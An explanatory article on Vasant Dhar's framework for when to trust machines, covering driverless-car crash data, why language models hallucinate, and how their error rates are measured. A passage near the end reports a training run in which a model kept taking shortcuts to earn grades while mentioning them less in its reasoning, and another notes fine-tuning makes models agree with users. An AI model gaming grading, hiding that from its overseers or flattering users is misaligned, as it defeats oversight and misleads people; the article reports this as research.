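# Vasant Dhar on large language models, hallucination and reliability

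## How does Vasant Dhar decide when a machine can be trusted?

Vasant Dhar, a professor at New York University, has long asked which decisions people can safely hand to a machine. He studied chemical engineering in Delhi, earned a doctorate in artificial intelligence at the University of Pittsburgh, and joined NYU's Stern School of Business in 1983. According to his faculty page, NYU Stern's *Vasant Dhar*, he brought machine learning (programs that find patterns in data rather than follow rules written by a person) to Wall Street in the 1990s and later founded SCT Capital Management, a hedge fund that also uses it. He hosts a podcast, *Brave New World*. His book *Thinking With Machines* came out in November 2025, and its press release, Business Wire's *AI Pioneer Vasant Dhar Releases Groundbreaking New Book*, billed it as "a definitive framework for when to trust AI".

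Much of Dhar's recent writing concerns large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Developers train these models on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next, then tune them to answer people. Dhar (2023) points out in *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* that a model has to learn a good deal about the world to continue text well. But he devised his test for trusting machines before these systems existed, for narrower programs such as those that pick trades or flag patients at risk.

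### The 2016 map

Dhar's test grew out of a personal puzzle. He was willing to let an algorithm trade his own money but hesitated to trust one with his health or to take his hands off the wheel of a driverless car, as he told Gerry Baker on The Wall Street Journal's podcast *Free Expression* on December 4, 2025. He had already turned the puzzle into a chart, the Decision Automation Map, in the Harvard Business Review article *When to Trust Robots with Decisions, and When Not To* (Dhar, 2016). He drew on 25 years of building prediction systems with collaborators in finance, healthcare, education and sports.

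The chart's two axes are predictability and cost per error, which an extract in NYU Stern's *Faculty News* calls "independent dimensions". Predictability is how much better than random the best available system does on a problem. This is a stricter standard than accuracy. If one patient in a hundred has a disease, a program that tells everyone they are healthy is right 99% of the time without distinguishing the sick from the healthy. Cost per error is the harm done by one wrong decision, in money or some other measure.

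A coin toss is at the bottom of the predictability scale because no amount of data helps predict it. Trading is only slightly more predictable, but a single bad trade costs little. Spam filtering is far more predictable, and a mistake means only that somebody misses an email. Predicting who will develop diabetes is harder than catching spam, and the health of a patient whom the system misses may suffer. Driverless cars rank high on predictability, but their mistakes have the worst consequences.

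The automation frontier is Dhar's line across the chart between decisions fit for machines and those to leave with people. It slopes upward because the worse the consequences of an error, the more predictable a problem must be before a machine should take it over. *From Model Design to Organizational Design* (2025), a paper on how organisations use generative AI, describes the frontier the same way. Under this rule, a trading program that is right barely more than half the time can fall on the machine's side of the line, while a self-driving car that is nearly always right stays on the human side.

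Whether a machine can be trusted with a problem can change. Better data raises predictability, and Dhar's favourite example of unused data comes from his own case. He told Baker that two experienced urologists could not explain his high readings on a prostate test, and he thinks a doctor should be able to look up thousands of patients with the same history and tell him what happened to them. Regulation and liability affect the other axis by changing the consequences of an error for whoever runs the system. Social norms determine how much error people will tolerate from a machine.

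The 2016 article also warns about cases that a system has never met before. A measured error rate describes only the cases that were measured, and new ones can always arise on the road. A later interview, *Thinking with Machines with Vasant Dhar*, also covers such edge cases in self-driving cars. In *Machines Make Mistakes*, a Newsweek article, Dhar (2019) discussed the Lion Air and Ethiopian Airlines crashes, where early evidence pointed to an automated anti-stall feature that even experienced pilots did not know well. He wanted manufacturers and airlines to share data from simulated failures of every component, and to design controls that give operators enough notice to take over. The map doesn't address this problem because it assigns a decision to either a machine or a person, and the trouble in those cockpits was in the handover from one to the other.

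### From map to heatmap

The chart has changed its name several times but kept its structure. Dhar called it a "trust matrix" in his TEDx talk *When Should We Trust Machines?* (2018), and it is the trust heatmap in the 2025 book. Acronym's *BTS*, a newsletter piece on the book, describes a predictability axis from totally random to a sure thing, a cost axis from nil to very high, and the same automation frontier between them. A machine can be trusted when its errors are rare enough to make their cost tolerable, or when each error does so little harm that more of them are acceptable.

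The main change is in how Dhar uses it. In 2016 he was dividing work between people and machines. By 2025 he was writing for everyone, "for grandma" included, and asking whether to trust a given system at all. In the book, he also treats positions on the chart as provisional. According to Acronym, driverless cars remain behind the frontier because their sensors can fail and they gather information from their surroundings less well than people do, but Dhar allows that 2025 may come to look like "an inflection point for AI in transportation".

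The notes to a 2026 interview, Using AI at Work's *Using AI vs Human Intelligence*, describe the two variables differently, as how often the system is wrong and what its errors lead to. Frequency of error is easier to explain than predictability, but it is a different quantity, as the example of the program that calls every patient healthy shows. The numbers Dhar gives in interviews are simple accuracy rates.

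### What the accuracy figures mean

On The Wall Street Journal's podcast, Dhar gave an accuracy figure for each of three fields. His trading algorithms are right 50 to 54% of the time, and he doubts that anyone will get much beyond 53% in financial markets. In healthcare "you might get" 75 to 80%. For driverless cars, his figure was 99.999999%. He attributed the differences to how much signal each problem contains. Market prices are mostly noise, he said, whereas a car's software can learn from clear right answers about what is a tree or a lane.

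These figures are illustrations and have no common unit. For trading, the percentage is a share of trades. For healthcare, it could be a share of diagnoses or of forecasts, and Dhar names no disease. For cars, it might count objects recognised, miles or whole trips, and the same driving would have an error rate about ten times higher per ten-mile trip than per mile. The figures support Dhar's rough ordering, but they can't be plotted on one axis.

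Dhar says people can make a living by being right 52% of the time because a slight edge multiplies over many attempts. He likes to compare this to tennis, where by his account Boris Becker won only 52% of his points but almost 80% of his matches. An example that is not Dhar's shows the arithmetic. Suppose a trader makes 1,000 independent bets, gains or loses exactly $1 on each, and wins 52% of the time. The average result is 520 wins and 480 losses, for a profit of $40. Luck typically shifts the number of wins by about 16 in either direction (the standard deviation). The break-even point of 500 wins is a little more than one standard deviation below the average, so the trader ends in profit about nine times in ten. The chance of a profit is about 62% with only 100 bets and over 99.9% with 10,000.

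This result depends heavily on its conditions. If all 1,000 bets depend on the same market movement, they amount to a single bet and the chance of profit falls back to 52%. The average gain is four cents per dollar staked, so fees of four cents per dollar would cancel it. And if losses are just 10% larger than gains, a trader who wins 52% of the time loses money on average. Dhar himself mentions the need for independent bets when he says that his losses don't matter much as long as his bets are diversified.

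It also matters who bears the errors. A trader can make up one day's losses with another day's gains. A hospital can similarly average over its patients, but a patient whose cancer it missed gains nothing from other people's correct diagnoses. Dhar poses his puzzle about his money and his health from the patient's point of view, and someone running a health system might draw the frontier elsewhere.

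Another example that is not Dhar's puts numbers on the slope of the frontier. Suppose automating a decision saves $1 each time, and the person who now makes it never errs. Automation saves money as long as the machine's error rate multiplied by the cost of an error stays below $1. If an error costs $10, the tolerable error rate is 10%, so the machine must be 90% accurate. If an error costs $100,000, the tolerable rate is 0.001%, so it must be 99.999% accurate. Each additional nine of accuracy allows for errors only ten times as costly. This calculation treats one loss of $100,000 as no worse than 100,000 losses of $1, so anyone who thinks many small savings can't make up for ruin or death will want a stricter limit.

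### Compared with whom?

The main objection to Dhar's framework starts from the fact that people also make mistakes. They misread scans and drive when they are tired or drunk. If a machine would replace a person, its error rate should be compared with that person's, not with zero.

In the last example, where an error costs $100,000, the tolerable error rate for the machine rises from 0.001% to 1.001% if the person makes a mistake 1% of the time. That is about a thousand times higher, and the saved dollar barely affects it. When the stakes are high, the decision therefore depends mainly on whether the machine errs less often than the person. A high cost per error is no reason to prefer the person, because a person's errors cost just as much.

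Dhar allows for this in his judgments more than in his chart, where the predictability axis compares the best system with chance, not with people. When he explained to Baker why we hesitate over driverless cars, he said only that "the cost of error is death", which is equally true of a car with a human driver. But the book does use a human baseline when it argues against driverless cars partly because they perceive the road less well than people do. When Baker asked whether machines will come to outdo most doctors and fund managers, Dhar thought this "largely true".

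Part of the difficulty is that the framework both explains why people are reluctant to trust machines and advises them when to be reluctant. The explanation can leave out the human error rate, since people often ignore it. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* reports work by Dietvorst and Bharti at the University of Chicago on why people reject algorithms that forecast better than humans, a habit the two researchers think "can have an enormous cost". If the framework's advice also left out the human error rate, it would turn this habit into policy.

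Driverless cars are now the best test because they have a long record. Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. By its own count, it had 82% fewer crashes with any injury than average human drivers in the same areas, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or worse, regardless of who was at fault. The second figure works out to about three serious crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58.

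Those numbers also show why an accuracy like 99.999999% is not very informative. Waymo has 0.01 serious-injury crashes per million miles, so 99.999999% of its miles pass without one. This matches Dhar's figure, though nothing suggests that he had this measure in mind. The human benchmark is 0.21 per million, or about 99.99998% of miles without such a crash. Both percentages look practically perfect, but the human benchmark has around twenty times as many serious crashes per mile.

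Waymo has an obvious interest in the result, but its method has passed peer review and uses crash reports that it must file with the federal road-safety regulator. An independent study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found that Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers, though by a smaller margin. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the study's figures as 1.28 crashes per million miles against 4.06 for people, over roughly 50 million miles. Results may vary by city. The headline of Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) suggests that Austin is an exception, but Waymo's own table shows 84% fewer injury crashes there than for human drivers.

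Some of the scepticism is about the data. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint*, complains that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers. Waymo concedes that no perfect comparison exists. It must report any contact that causes damage, while most human crash data begin with a police report, and federal estimates suggest that about a third of human injury crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo adjusts for this when comparing crashes with any injury but not when comparing those with serious injuries, which probably makes human drivers look safer in the second comparison than they are. The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers. Sober, attentive drivers would set a higher standard, but nobody knows how many miles they drive.

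The more serious limits concern conditions the cars have not yet met, which Dhar warned about in 2016. They drive only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance, as analysts told Quartz (2026) in effect, and Waymo's human benchmark leaves out freeways. None of the five cities gets much snow. Waymo's cars have also driven too few miles to show much about fatal crashes, however good their record on injuries. In an op-ed discussed in Schneier on Security's *AI vs. Human Drivers*, a neurosurgeon calls driverless cars a "public health breakthrough" and puts American road deaths at more than 39,000 a year. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles annually, so at the national average one would expect only three or four deaths in the distance Waymo has covered.

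Fully automated taxis are now an ordinary service in several American cities, though as recently as mid-2025 *From Model Design to Organizational Design* used Dhar's map to argue that for driverless cars "even modest residual inaccuracies render full automation impractical". Their arrival is consistent with Dhar's view, since he always expected problems to cross the frontier as predictability improved. But he has never put numbers on the frontier, so no crash rate could show that a car was on the wrong side of it. Comparing the cars with human drivers does give a definite answer, and it favours the machine on the streets where Waymo has driven most.

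## Why does Dhar say language models are not designed to be truthful?

A false sentence from a language model can be hard to notice because it can look just like a true one. Dhar traces this problem to how developers build the models. He told Baker that the models "are not designed to be truthful" but "designed to be sensible". The Times of India draws the same contrast in its headline, *AI is designed to make sense, not be truthful*.

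### How finishing sentences taught models about the world

Dhar attributes the breakthrough to luck, because Google wanted to finish people's sentences in Gmail and the internet held enough text to train a program to do it. The task is much older. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) describe programs from the 1980s and 1990s that predicted each word from the two before it. Given "She lost it and was completely out of", such a program uses only "out of", which doesn't indicate whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. If men and women are equally common in the text, it will get at least half of these sentences wrong.

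To do better, a program has to keep track of who the sentence is about, and harder sentences require facts about the world. Dhar gives the example of a chicken that didn't cross the road "because it was wet" or "because it was tired". "It" refers to the road in the first case and the chicken in the second, but grammar alone doesn't show which. Early versions of ChatGPT failed a similar puzzle about a trophy and a suitcase, but later versions solved it.

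Training on text rewards a model only for giving a high probability to the words that came next, whether or not they were true. A model learns that Paris is the capital of France because the fact appears often in the text. It also learns what a birthday or a legal citation looks like, and it can produce one that has no basis in fact.

Dhar calls truth "an afterthought" because developers work on a model's accuracy only after its initial training. They employ "armies of human beings" to flag answers that are wrong, sexist or racist, then fine-tune the model on those judgments. These reviewers see a tiny share of the questions that users will ask, and they can vouch only for answers they are able to check. *A practical risk framework for large language model use* warns life scientists that fine-tuning on human feedback also makes models tend to agree with their users, which is a particular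 danger to a researcher who wants criticism.

Dhar's phrase fits the first stage of training better than the finished product. According to OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research by Kalai and colleagues, under the company's rules it is better for a model to admit uncertainty than to give confident information that may be wrong. Fine-tuning also makes models less likely to repeat common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Developers do try to make models truthful, but they have no training method that guarantees it.

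### Is "hallucination" the wrong word?

Dhar thinks "hallucination" is "a bit of a misnomer" because "machines make everything up". In his view, a model produces a correct capital city and an invented birthday by the same process, choosing likely words one after another, so the word wrongly implies that the invented birthday is a malfunction. Kalai and colleagues use the word despite a different reservation, that human hallucination is a matter of perception.

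In the 2023 draft of *The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence*, Dhar used the word "hallucinating" without objection, describing it as "filling in their knowledge gaps with answers that look credible but are incorrect". This seems to conflict with his later account, because having knowledge gaps implies that a model also has some knowledge.

The two accounts fit together if one describes the process and the other describes when it fails. A model continues the text whether or not its training has settled the answer, but the likely continuation is usually true if it has and only plausible if it hasn't. The account based on gaps in training is more useful for deciding which answers to check. "Machines make everything up" correctly describes the process, but taken alone it implies that a model is as unreliable about the capital of France as about a stranger's birthday.

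### What the training text passes on

The 2023 draft has a second explanation for false statements. Developers don't curate the training text, so models "pick up on the falsehoods, biases, and noise" in it. The version that Dhar published in *Communications of the ACM* in November 2024 keeps this sentence almost word for word. After it, he added that language models "are not explicitly designed to be truthful", although people expect them to be correct. The contrast he now draws in interviews therefore entered the paper between the draft and publication. He also removed a suggestion that combining neural networks with the older kind of AI that follows written rules might be the remedy.

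A footnote to the draft qualifies the word "uncurated" by saying that developers did choose their sources. In 2025 Dhar told Baker that Google, Anthropic and others give "a tremendous amount of attention" to the quality of their data. One of the companies' worries is that models will learn from text that other models wrote. Dhar also wondered how far a model's answers would shift if credible scientists began to call the moon landings a hoax.

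If bad text were the whole problem, better text would solve it. Kalai and his colleagues show that it wouldn't.

### Why perfect text would still produce errors

Their argument starts from a simpler task than writing. Take a pile of statements, half of them true ones from the training text and half of them false ones picked at random, and sort the true from the false. Any language model can do this after a fashion: count a statement as true if the model gives it more than a certain probability. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of false statements must be at least about twice its error rate at sorting, less two corrections:

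false statements ≥ 2 × sorting errors − (valid answers ÷ wrong answers) − miscalibration

For birthdays, the first correction is about half a percentage point, because each person has 364 wrong dates and only two valid answers, the right date and "I don't know". The other correction measures one way a model's probabilities can fail to match the text it learned from, and ordinary training keeps it small. If nothing in the text helps with a set of birthdays, sorting valid answers from wrong ones is no better than chance. The sorting error rate is then 50%, which pushes the rate of false statements towards 100%.

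The proof uses an idea from Alan Turing to estimate how many facts are like this. Turing estimated how much of a population a sample had missed by counting the things that appeared in it exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, roughly 20% of the birthdays that come up later will be new to the model, and it should get at least about 20% of them wrong before fine-tuning. This doesn't affect Einstein's birthday, because it appears so often. The calculation assumes that facts are unrelated, which suits birthdays better than history or medicine.

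This supports Dhar's view that falsehood comes from the training objective. But *Why Language Models Hallucinate* also says that the result doesn't depend on next-word prediction, since it applies to any model fitted to the patterns of language. Some errors have other causes. When asked how many Ds are in DEEPSEEK, DeepSeek-V3 answered two or three across ten separate trials. DeepSeek-R1, a related model that works through problems in steps, spelled the word out and found one. V3 made the error because it was badly suited to counting letters, not because it lacked a fact.

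The following example, which is not from the paper, shows how training handles a fact the model lacks. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the words that came next. Suppose those words are the birthday of someone the model has never read about. If the model gives all 365 dates the same probability, the average penalty is 5.9. If it puts half its probability on one date and spreads the rest evenly over the others, the average penalty rises to 6.6. Training therefore discourages false confidence, and the even spread accurately reflects the model's lack of information. But a chatbot that picks one date from that spread will be wrong 364 times out of 365, and its answer won't show the reader how uncertain the model was.

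A model can avoid hallucinating by answering "I don't know". A program that looks up a fixed list of answers, does sums on a calculator and otherwise declines to answer would never hallucinate. Kalai and colleagues therefore reject the common claim that hallucinations are inevitable. Their proof applies to models that have completed only the first stage of training, and developers can teach a model to decline afterwards.

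### Tests that reward guessing

Developers have had reason not to make models too good at admitting they don't know an answer, because most tests of language models give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". *Why Language Models Hallucinate* examines ten popular tests. Nine give no credit for declining to answer, and the tenth gives partial credit at most.

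Suppose a correct answer earns one point and a model's best guess has a 30% chance of being right. If wrong answers lose no points, guessing earns 0.3 points on average and "I don't know" earns zero, so the model should guess. If a wrong answer loses one point, guessing loses 0.4 points on average (0.3 − 0.7), so the model should decline. With that penalty, the model should guess only when it is more than 50% likely to be right. A penalty of three points raises the threshold to 75%, and nine points raise it to 90%. Dhar's automation frontier slopes upward for the same reason, which is that larger penalties for errors require a higher chance of being right.

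The scoring method determines which of two OpenAI models ranks higher. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% incorrectly, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% incorrectly, and declined 52%. The older model is ahead by two percentage points on accuracy alone. But if each correct answer earns a point and each wrong answer loses one, the older model scores −51 per hundred questions and the newer one scores −4.

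Most of the people who made this argument worked at OpenAI, and they blame tests for much of the problem. Leaderboards influence which models developers release, but a company can penalise errors in its own training however public tests are scored. They propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in each question, so that a model can guess when guessing is harmless and decline to answer otherwise.

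### Can a model tell when it is guessing?

That remedy works only if a model has some information about whether it is right. Dhar told Baker that models "don't know whether it's true or false", only that it makes sense. He is right that training to predict text involves no check against the world, but if he means that models have no information about their own accuracy, the claim is too strong.

The example of the unknown birthday already suggests this, since the model's probabilities show its ignorance. Real models behave similarly. Before fine-tuning, OpenAI's GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, meaning that answers it rated 70% likely were right about 70% of the time. Fine-tuning is meant to make the model more truthful, but it made these ratings a less reliable guide to which answers were true. Kalai and colleagues also cite earlier research that found signs of factual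 accuracy in models' internal activity.

Some models also act on such information. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models to classify microbes whose names the researchers had made up, and told them they could answer "NA". Overall, 66% of the responses were "NA", the correct answer. The best model, gpt-5-nano, invented an answer for 0.5% of the names, and the worst, a small Llama model, for 92%. A model that always answered "NA" would have got a perfect score, so the test can't show how well a model separates what it knows from what it doesn't.

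A better measure includes both how many questions a model answers and how many of those answers are wrong. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) used both to test ways of making the model Qwen3-14B more selective. The baseline filter let an answer through only if the model's confidence, adjusted to match its past accuracy, was high enough. On a set of trivia questions, a selector trained to choose which answers to give let more through than the filter did, and a smaller share of them were wrong. So developers can do better than filtering answers by the model's confidence, at least for questions of this kind.

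The leading models of late 2025 still used such information badly. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) put the 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of their work published in *Nature*. All four models declined more often when the instructions offered more credit for declining. But when the scoring favored answering only if a model was more than 75% sure, each would have scored higher by declining every question, because fewer than 75% of the answers it gave were right. This supports Dhar's main point that nothing guarantees an answer is true, even from a model that can partly tell when it is guessing.

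As a simple safeguard in the same experiment, each model answered a question twice, compared its answers and declined if they disagreed. This reduced errors in all four models. It also lowered their accuracy scores, because some of the withheld answers were right, so a developer competing on accuracy alone would leave the safeguard out.

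## Why is it hard to know how often a language model is wrong?

Dhar's framework needs an error rate to determine which side of the automation frontier a decision falls on. An engineer can estimate a spam filter's error rate by checking its verdicts on a few thousand emails, and can expect about the same share of mistakes next week. This works because the filter does only one task and always gives the same verdict on the same email. The rate is harder to estimate for a language model, which does many tasks and can give different answers to the same prompt.

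### When the same question gets a different answer

In MarketWatch's 2026 *My Interview with AI Expert, Author, and Professor Vasant Dhar*, Dhar said he had asked ChatGPT whether to buy several investments, including Nvidia, the Chinese carmaker BYD and the S&P 500 share index, and got a different answer when he asked again later. He added that the answers are "highly sensitive to how you frame the question".

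This is an anecdote, and Dhar didn't say how many times he asked, how long he waited between attempts or which version of ChatGPT he used. Prices and news may have changed in the meantime, which could have justified a different answer. A proper trial would give the same model the same prompt many times, with the same information available to it.

Still, some variation is built in. A chatbot usually picks each word at random from the likely ones, favoring the likeliest, and one different word early on can change the rest of the answer. Developers can turn the randomness down, which makes the same answer come up more often but doesn't make it more likely to be right. Even then, the answer can still change when a user rewords the question. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, now checks separately whether a model's decision holds when the options are moved or reworded, or the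 question is negated.

Before ChatGPT came out, *Bias and Noise in Humans & AI* (Dhar, 2022) divided decision errors into consistent ones, called bias, and inconsistent ones, called noise. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos too heavy is biased, and one that gives a different weight each time is noisy. Dhar drew on research on human judgment and also discussed noise with the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. He drew as well on two decades of running a trading platform, where he found that bias and noise show up "very differently" in algorithms than in people.

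Language models can give different answers to the same input. In his 2023 paper, Dhar wrote that we associate this behavior with humans, and that "until now, we have expected consistency from machines." He acknowledged that the variation might look like creativity, but thought it posed severe risks in a system whose workings people can't see.

Noise does, however, give a minimum error rate even when nobody knows the right answers. Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions twice and its two answers disagree on 20 of them. Exactly one answer in each of those 20 pairs is wrong, so at least 20 of the 200 answers, or 10%, are wrong.

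The calculation can't give a useful maximum error rate. The other 80 pairs could all be right or all be wrong, so the true rate could be anything from 10% to 90%. A model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time. In Dhar's terms, asking twice can expose noise but not bias. The calculation also assumes that each question has one right answer that doesn't change between the two attempts. Whether to buy Nvidia shares has a right answer only in hindsight, and even then it depends on how long the buyer meant to hold them.

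### How much do the answers vary?

Models answer short questions with definite answers more consistently than Dhar's anecdote might suggest. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) used language models to answer the questions in a game of twenty questions, and sampled three answers to each. All three agreed on 91.9% to 95.6% of the questions, depending on the model. Most of the disagreements involved a label for uncertainty rather than a yes in one answer and a no in another.

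Total scores can be steadier still. *Comparing Large Language Models on Scrum Certification-Style Questions* (2026) ran practice exams on Scrum, a method of managing projects, five times for each combination of model and instructions. The best and worst of the five scores never differed by more than 1.6 percentage points. But the total can stay the same while individual answers change, for example if ten go from right to wrong and ten others go from wrong to right. A company that asks a model thousands of questions can plan around the average, but a person who asks one question can't tell from the average whether that answer is right.

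The kind of question matters more. In *Large Language Models as Supervised Extraction Assistants* (2026), researchers gave a DeepSeek model the same paper and the same 44 questions about it eight times, then measured how similar the answers were, with 1 as the highest score. Answers to factual questions, such as the paper's publication reference, scored 0.921, while answers to questions that asked for a justification scored 0.551. Part of that gap must come from wording, since two explanations can make the same point in different sentences. But Dhar's question about which shares to buy is much closer to a request for justification than to a factual question.

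Over longer periods, a changed answer can also be a correction. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* analyses 22 of those questions. Many of the answers were reliable and accurate, and the charity found clear failures of consistency in only a handful of cases, including one model that abandoned a coherent answer altogether. It also found chatbots giving outdated information as current after a policy or figure had changed, when a changed answer would have been better.

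### Knowledge that nobody can read

If people could see how a model reaches its answers, they might not need to infer its reliability from repeated trials. The expert systems that dominated AI from the late 1960s to the late 1980s came close to allowing this because they stored their knowledge as "if this, then that" rules written by people. Mycin, an early example, diagnosed blood diseases.

Dhar illustrates the approach with a rule that links excess bilirubin, a substance in the blood, to pallor. Because the rule is readable, a doctor could object that excess bilirubin usually turns the skin yellow, not pale, and an engineer could then correct that one line.

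The drawback was that getting the rules from experts could take years or even decades. The systems also became brittle as they grew, and they made errors of common sense because nobody could write down everything that people take for granted.

A language model is built on a neural network, which learns from data by adjusting the strengths of the connections (the weights) between its artificial neurons. Dhar says its knowledge of how things relate is "smeared across the weights", so there is no line about bilirubin, for example, that a doctor could read. Dhar adds that these systems have a very limited ability to explain themselves compared with people.

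Opacity makes it harder to apply a measured error rate to new cases, even when the rate itself is sound. A hospital can score a neural network on 1,000 past cases as easily as it can score a set of rules. With rules, an engineer can also look up which ones apply to a new case and check whether they make sense. With a network, the hospital has to assume that the new case is like the ones it tested, without knowing which differences would change the answer.

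Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer. This reasoning is more text from the same network and can leave out what the model did, so it may not bring back what expert systems offered. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts (ways of earning a good grade without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

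The model kept taking shortcuts but learned to mention them less often. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the details from Google's full safety report. During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. In a comparable run where the reasoning was hidden from the grading, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline.

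This was a small run and not part of any model that Google released. It also concerned cheating on training tasks, not false statements to users. The 11.2% figure is perhaps more informative for an ordinary reader, because it comes from the start of the run, before the penalty had taken effect. Someone who checks a model's reasoning may well find a mistake, but finding none is weaker evidence that the answer is sound.

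### One model, many places on the map

Dhar drew his map for programs with one job. In a single conversation, a language model might answer questions about a capital city, a drug dose and a share price. Each question has its own predictability and cost per error, so we can place each use on the map, but not the model as a whole.

We judge people's reliability by generalising from one ability to another. For example, we assume that someone who can prove a theorem can count the mugs on a table. This kind of inference fails for language models, and the tasks on which it fails have changed over time. In 2023, Dhar gave ChatGPT the sentence "the trophy wouldn't fit into the suitcase because it was too small" and asked what "it" was. ChatGPT wrongly chose the trophy, which would have been right if the sentence had said "big" instead of "small".

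Later versions solved that puzzle, but it is so well known that it could easily have been in their training text. New questions provide better evidence. For *Humanity's First Exam*, a test from Google DeepMind, Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026) wrote 544 elementary prompts, some on common sense and simple physics. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. Across all the models tested, 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception tasks, such as counting how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Models from several companies got the mug question wrong, even though AI has helped to make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow.

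The exam also shows that a single attempt can overstate a model's reliability. Its prompts come in families of four, each with an original and three variants that change the wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). When models had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and these variants, the average for the top five fell to 85.8%. The leader, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4%. Some of this drop comes simply from requiring several correct answers in a row. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors fall at random, it will get four answers in a row right only about 89% of the time.

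Models with error rates of 2% to 4% on one test look far worse on another. Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced the second test in *AA-Omniscience* (2025), with 6,000 questions about specialised facts on 42 topics. On the current version of AA-Omniscience, GPT-6.2 Astra has a hallucination rate of 59% and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol has a rate of 55%, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026).

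These figures measure how often a model guesses when it doesn't know the correct answer. They leave out the questions it got right, so they don't mean that more than half of the models' answers are false. Astra often guessed when it didn't know the answer, but it still had the second-highest accuracy on the test, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

The choice of what to divide by can change an error rate dramatically. Take gpt-5-thinking-mini's SimpleQA results again (22% right, 26% wrong, 52% declined). The same 26 wrong answers per hundred questions give three different rates:

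| Wrong answers as a share of | Error rate |
|---|---|
| all questions | 26% |
| questions the model answered | 54% |
| questions the model did not get right | 33% |

AA-Omniscience uses the last of these. Someone deciding whether to believe an answer needs the second, because they already know the model didn't decline to answer.

The two tests differ as much in their questions as in their arithmetic. *Humanity's First Exam* asks for things most people can do, and AA-Omniscience asks for facts most people would have to look up. Both favour questions models find hard. Kelly and colleagues kept an original prompt only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it in four attempts. When Artificial Analysis (2026) revised its test in October, it removed questions that had become too easy and rewrote faulty ones. This is reasonable for comparing models, since a question every model gets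 right doesn't show how they differ. But it means that neither test samples the questions people actually ask, so neither rate can be placed directly on Dhar's map.

The revision also makes it harder to compare results over time. In June 2026, the arrowtsx.dev blog post *Bigger models are not the way* listed hallucination rates on the earlier version of the test: 86% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 48% for Claude Fable 5 and 36% for Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI's models do seem to guess less than they did, but the new questions could account for some of the fall from 86% to 59%.

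A hospital or a bank could avoid most of these problems by testing a model several times on its own questions, in its staff's wording. This would give it an error rate that fits its use, but only for the version it tested. None of the top three models in Artificial Analysis's overall ranking on October 27, 2026 was still in the top three on November 17.

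## Where would Dhar rely on a language model, and where not?

How far Dhar would rely on a language model depends on the field. He welcomes language models as partners in long-term investing. He expects doctors to depend on AI, though he wouldn't let an algorithm diagnose him on its own. He worries most about chatbots that keep young people company.

### Investing with a grounded model

Dhar told MarketWatch that people who trade often without a tested system will lose money, and will lose it faster the more they trade. Picking companies for the long term is different because it requires imagining several possible futures, and he thinks a language model can help with that. He fears that a model will make a confident recommendation with no real data behind it. He would rely on a system only after testing its outputs and seeing how much they change with a different investment thesis.

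Dhar's safeguard is grounding, or tying a model's answer to supplied data, documents or a fixed method that someone can check. *DBOT* (Dhar and Sedoc, 2025) describes one such system, the Damodaran Bot, which values companies in the manner of Aswath Damodaran, an NYU finance professor who has published thousands of valuations. Dhar and Sedoc had reason to distrust a plain chatbot, since ChatGPT reversed its advice on Nvidia and BYD within minutes when they reworded their question.

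Dhar and Sedoc also tried simpler remedies. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on Damodaran's blog produced reports in his style but without his analysis, because the model generated the values itself instead of calculating them with an outside tool. The "deep research" modes of Google's and OpenAI's models, which plan a search, read websites and write up the results, did better, but their reports relied on other people's published valuations and gave little attention to the company's cash flows. Dhar and Sedoc compared the results by their own judgement, without scores, and newer models have since replaced the ones they tried.

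DBOT leaves the arithmetic to Damodaran's spreadsheet. Its inputs are the company's latest financial statements, interest rates and other economic data, analysts' forecasts, figures for similar companies, and news. Several language models, each with its own task, turn these into four "value drivers": sales growth, operating margin (the share of sales left after operating costs), the cost of capital (the return that investors require) and reinvestment efficiency (sales per dollar of capital). The drivers determine how much cash the company will generate each year:

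free cash flow = sales × operating margin × (1 − tax rate) − increase in sales ÷ sales per dollar of capital

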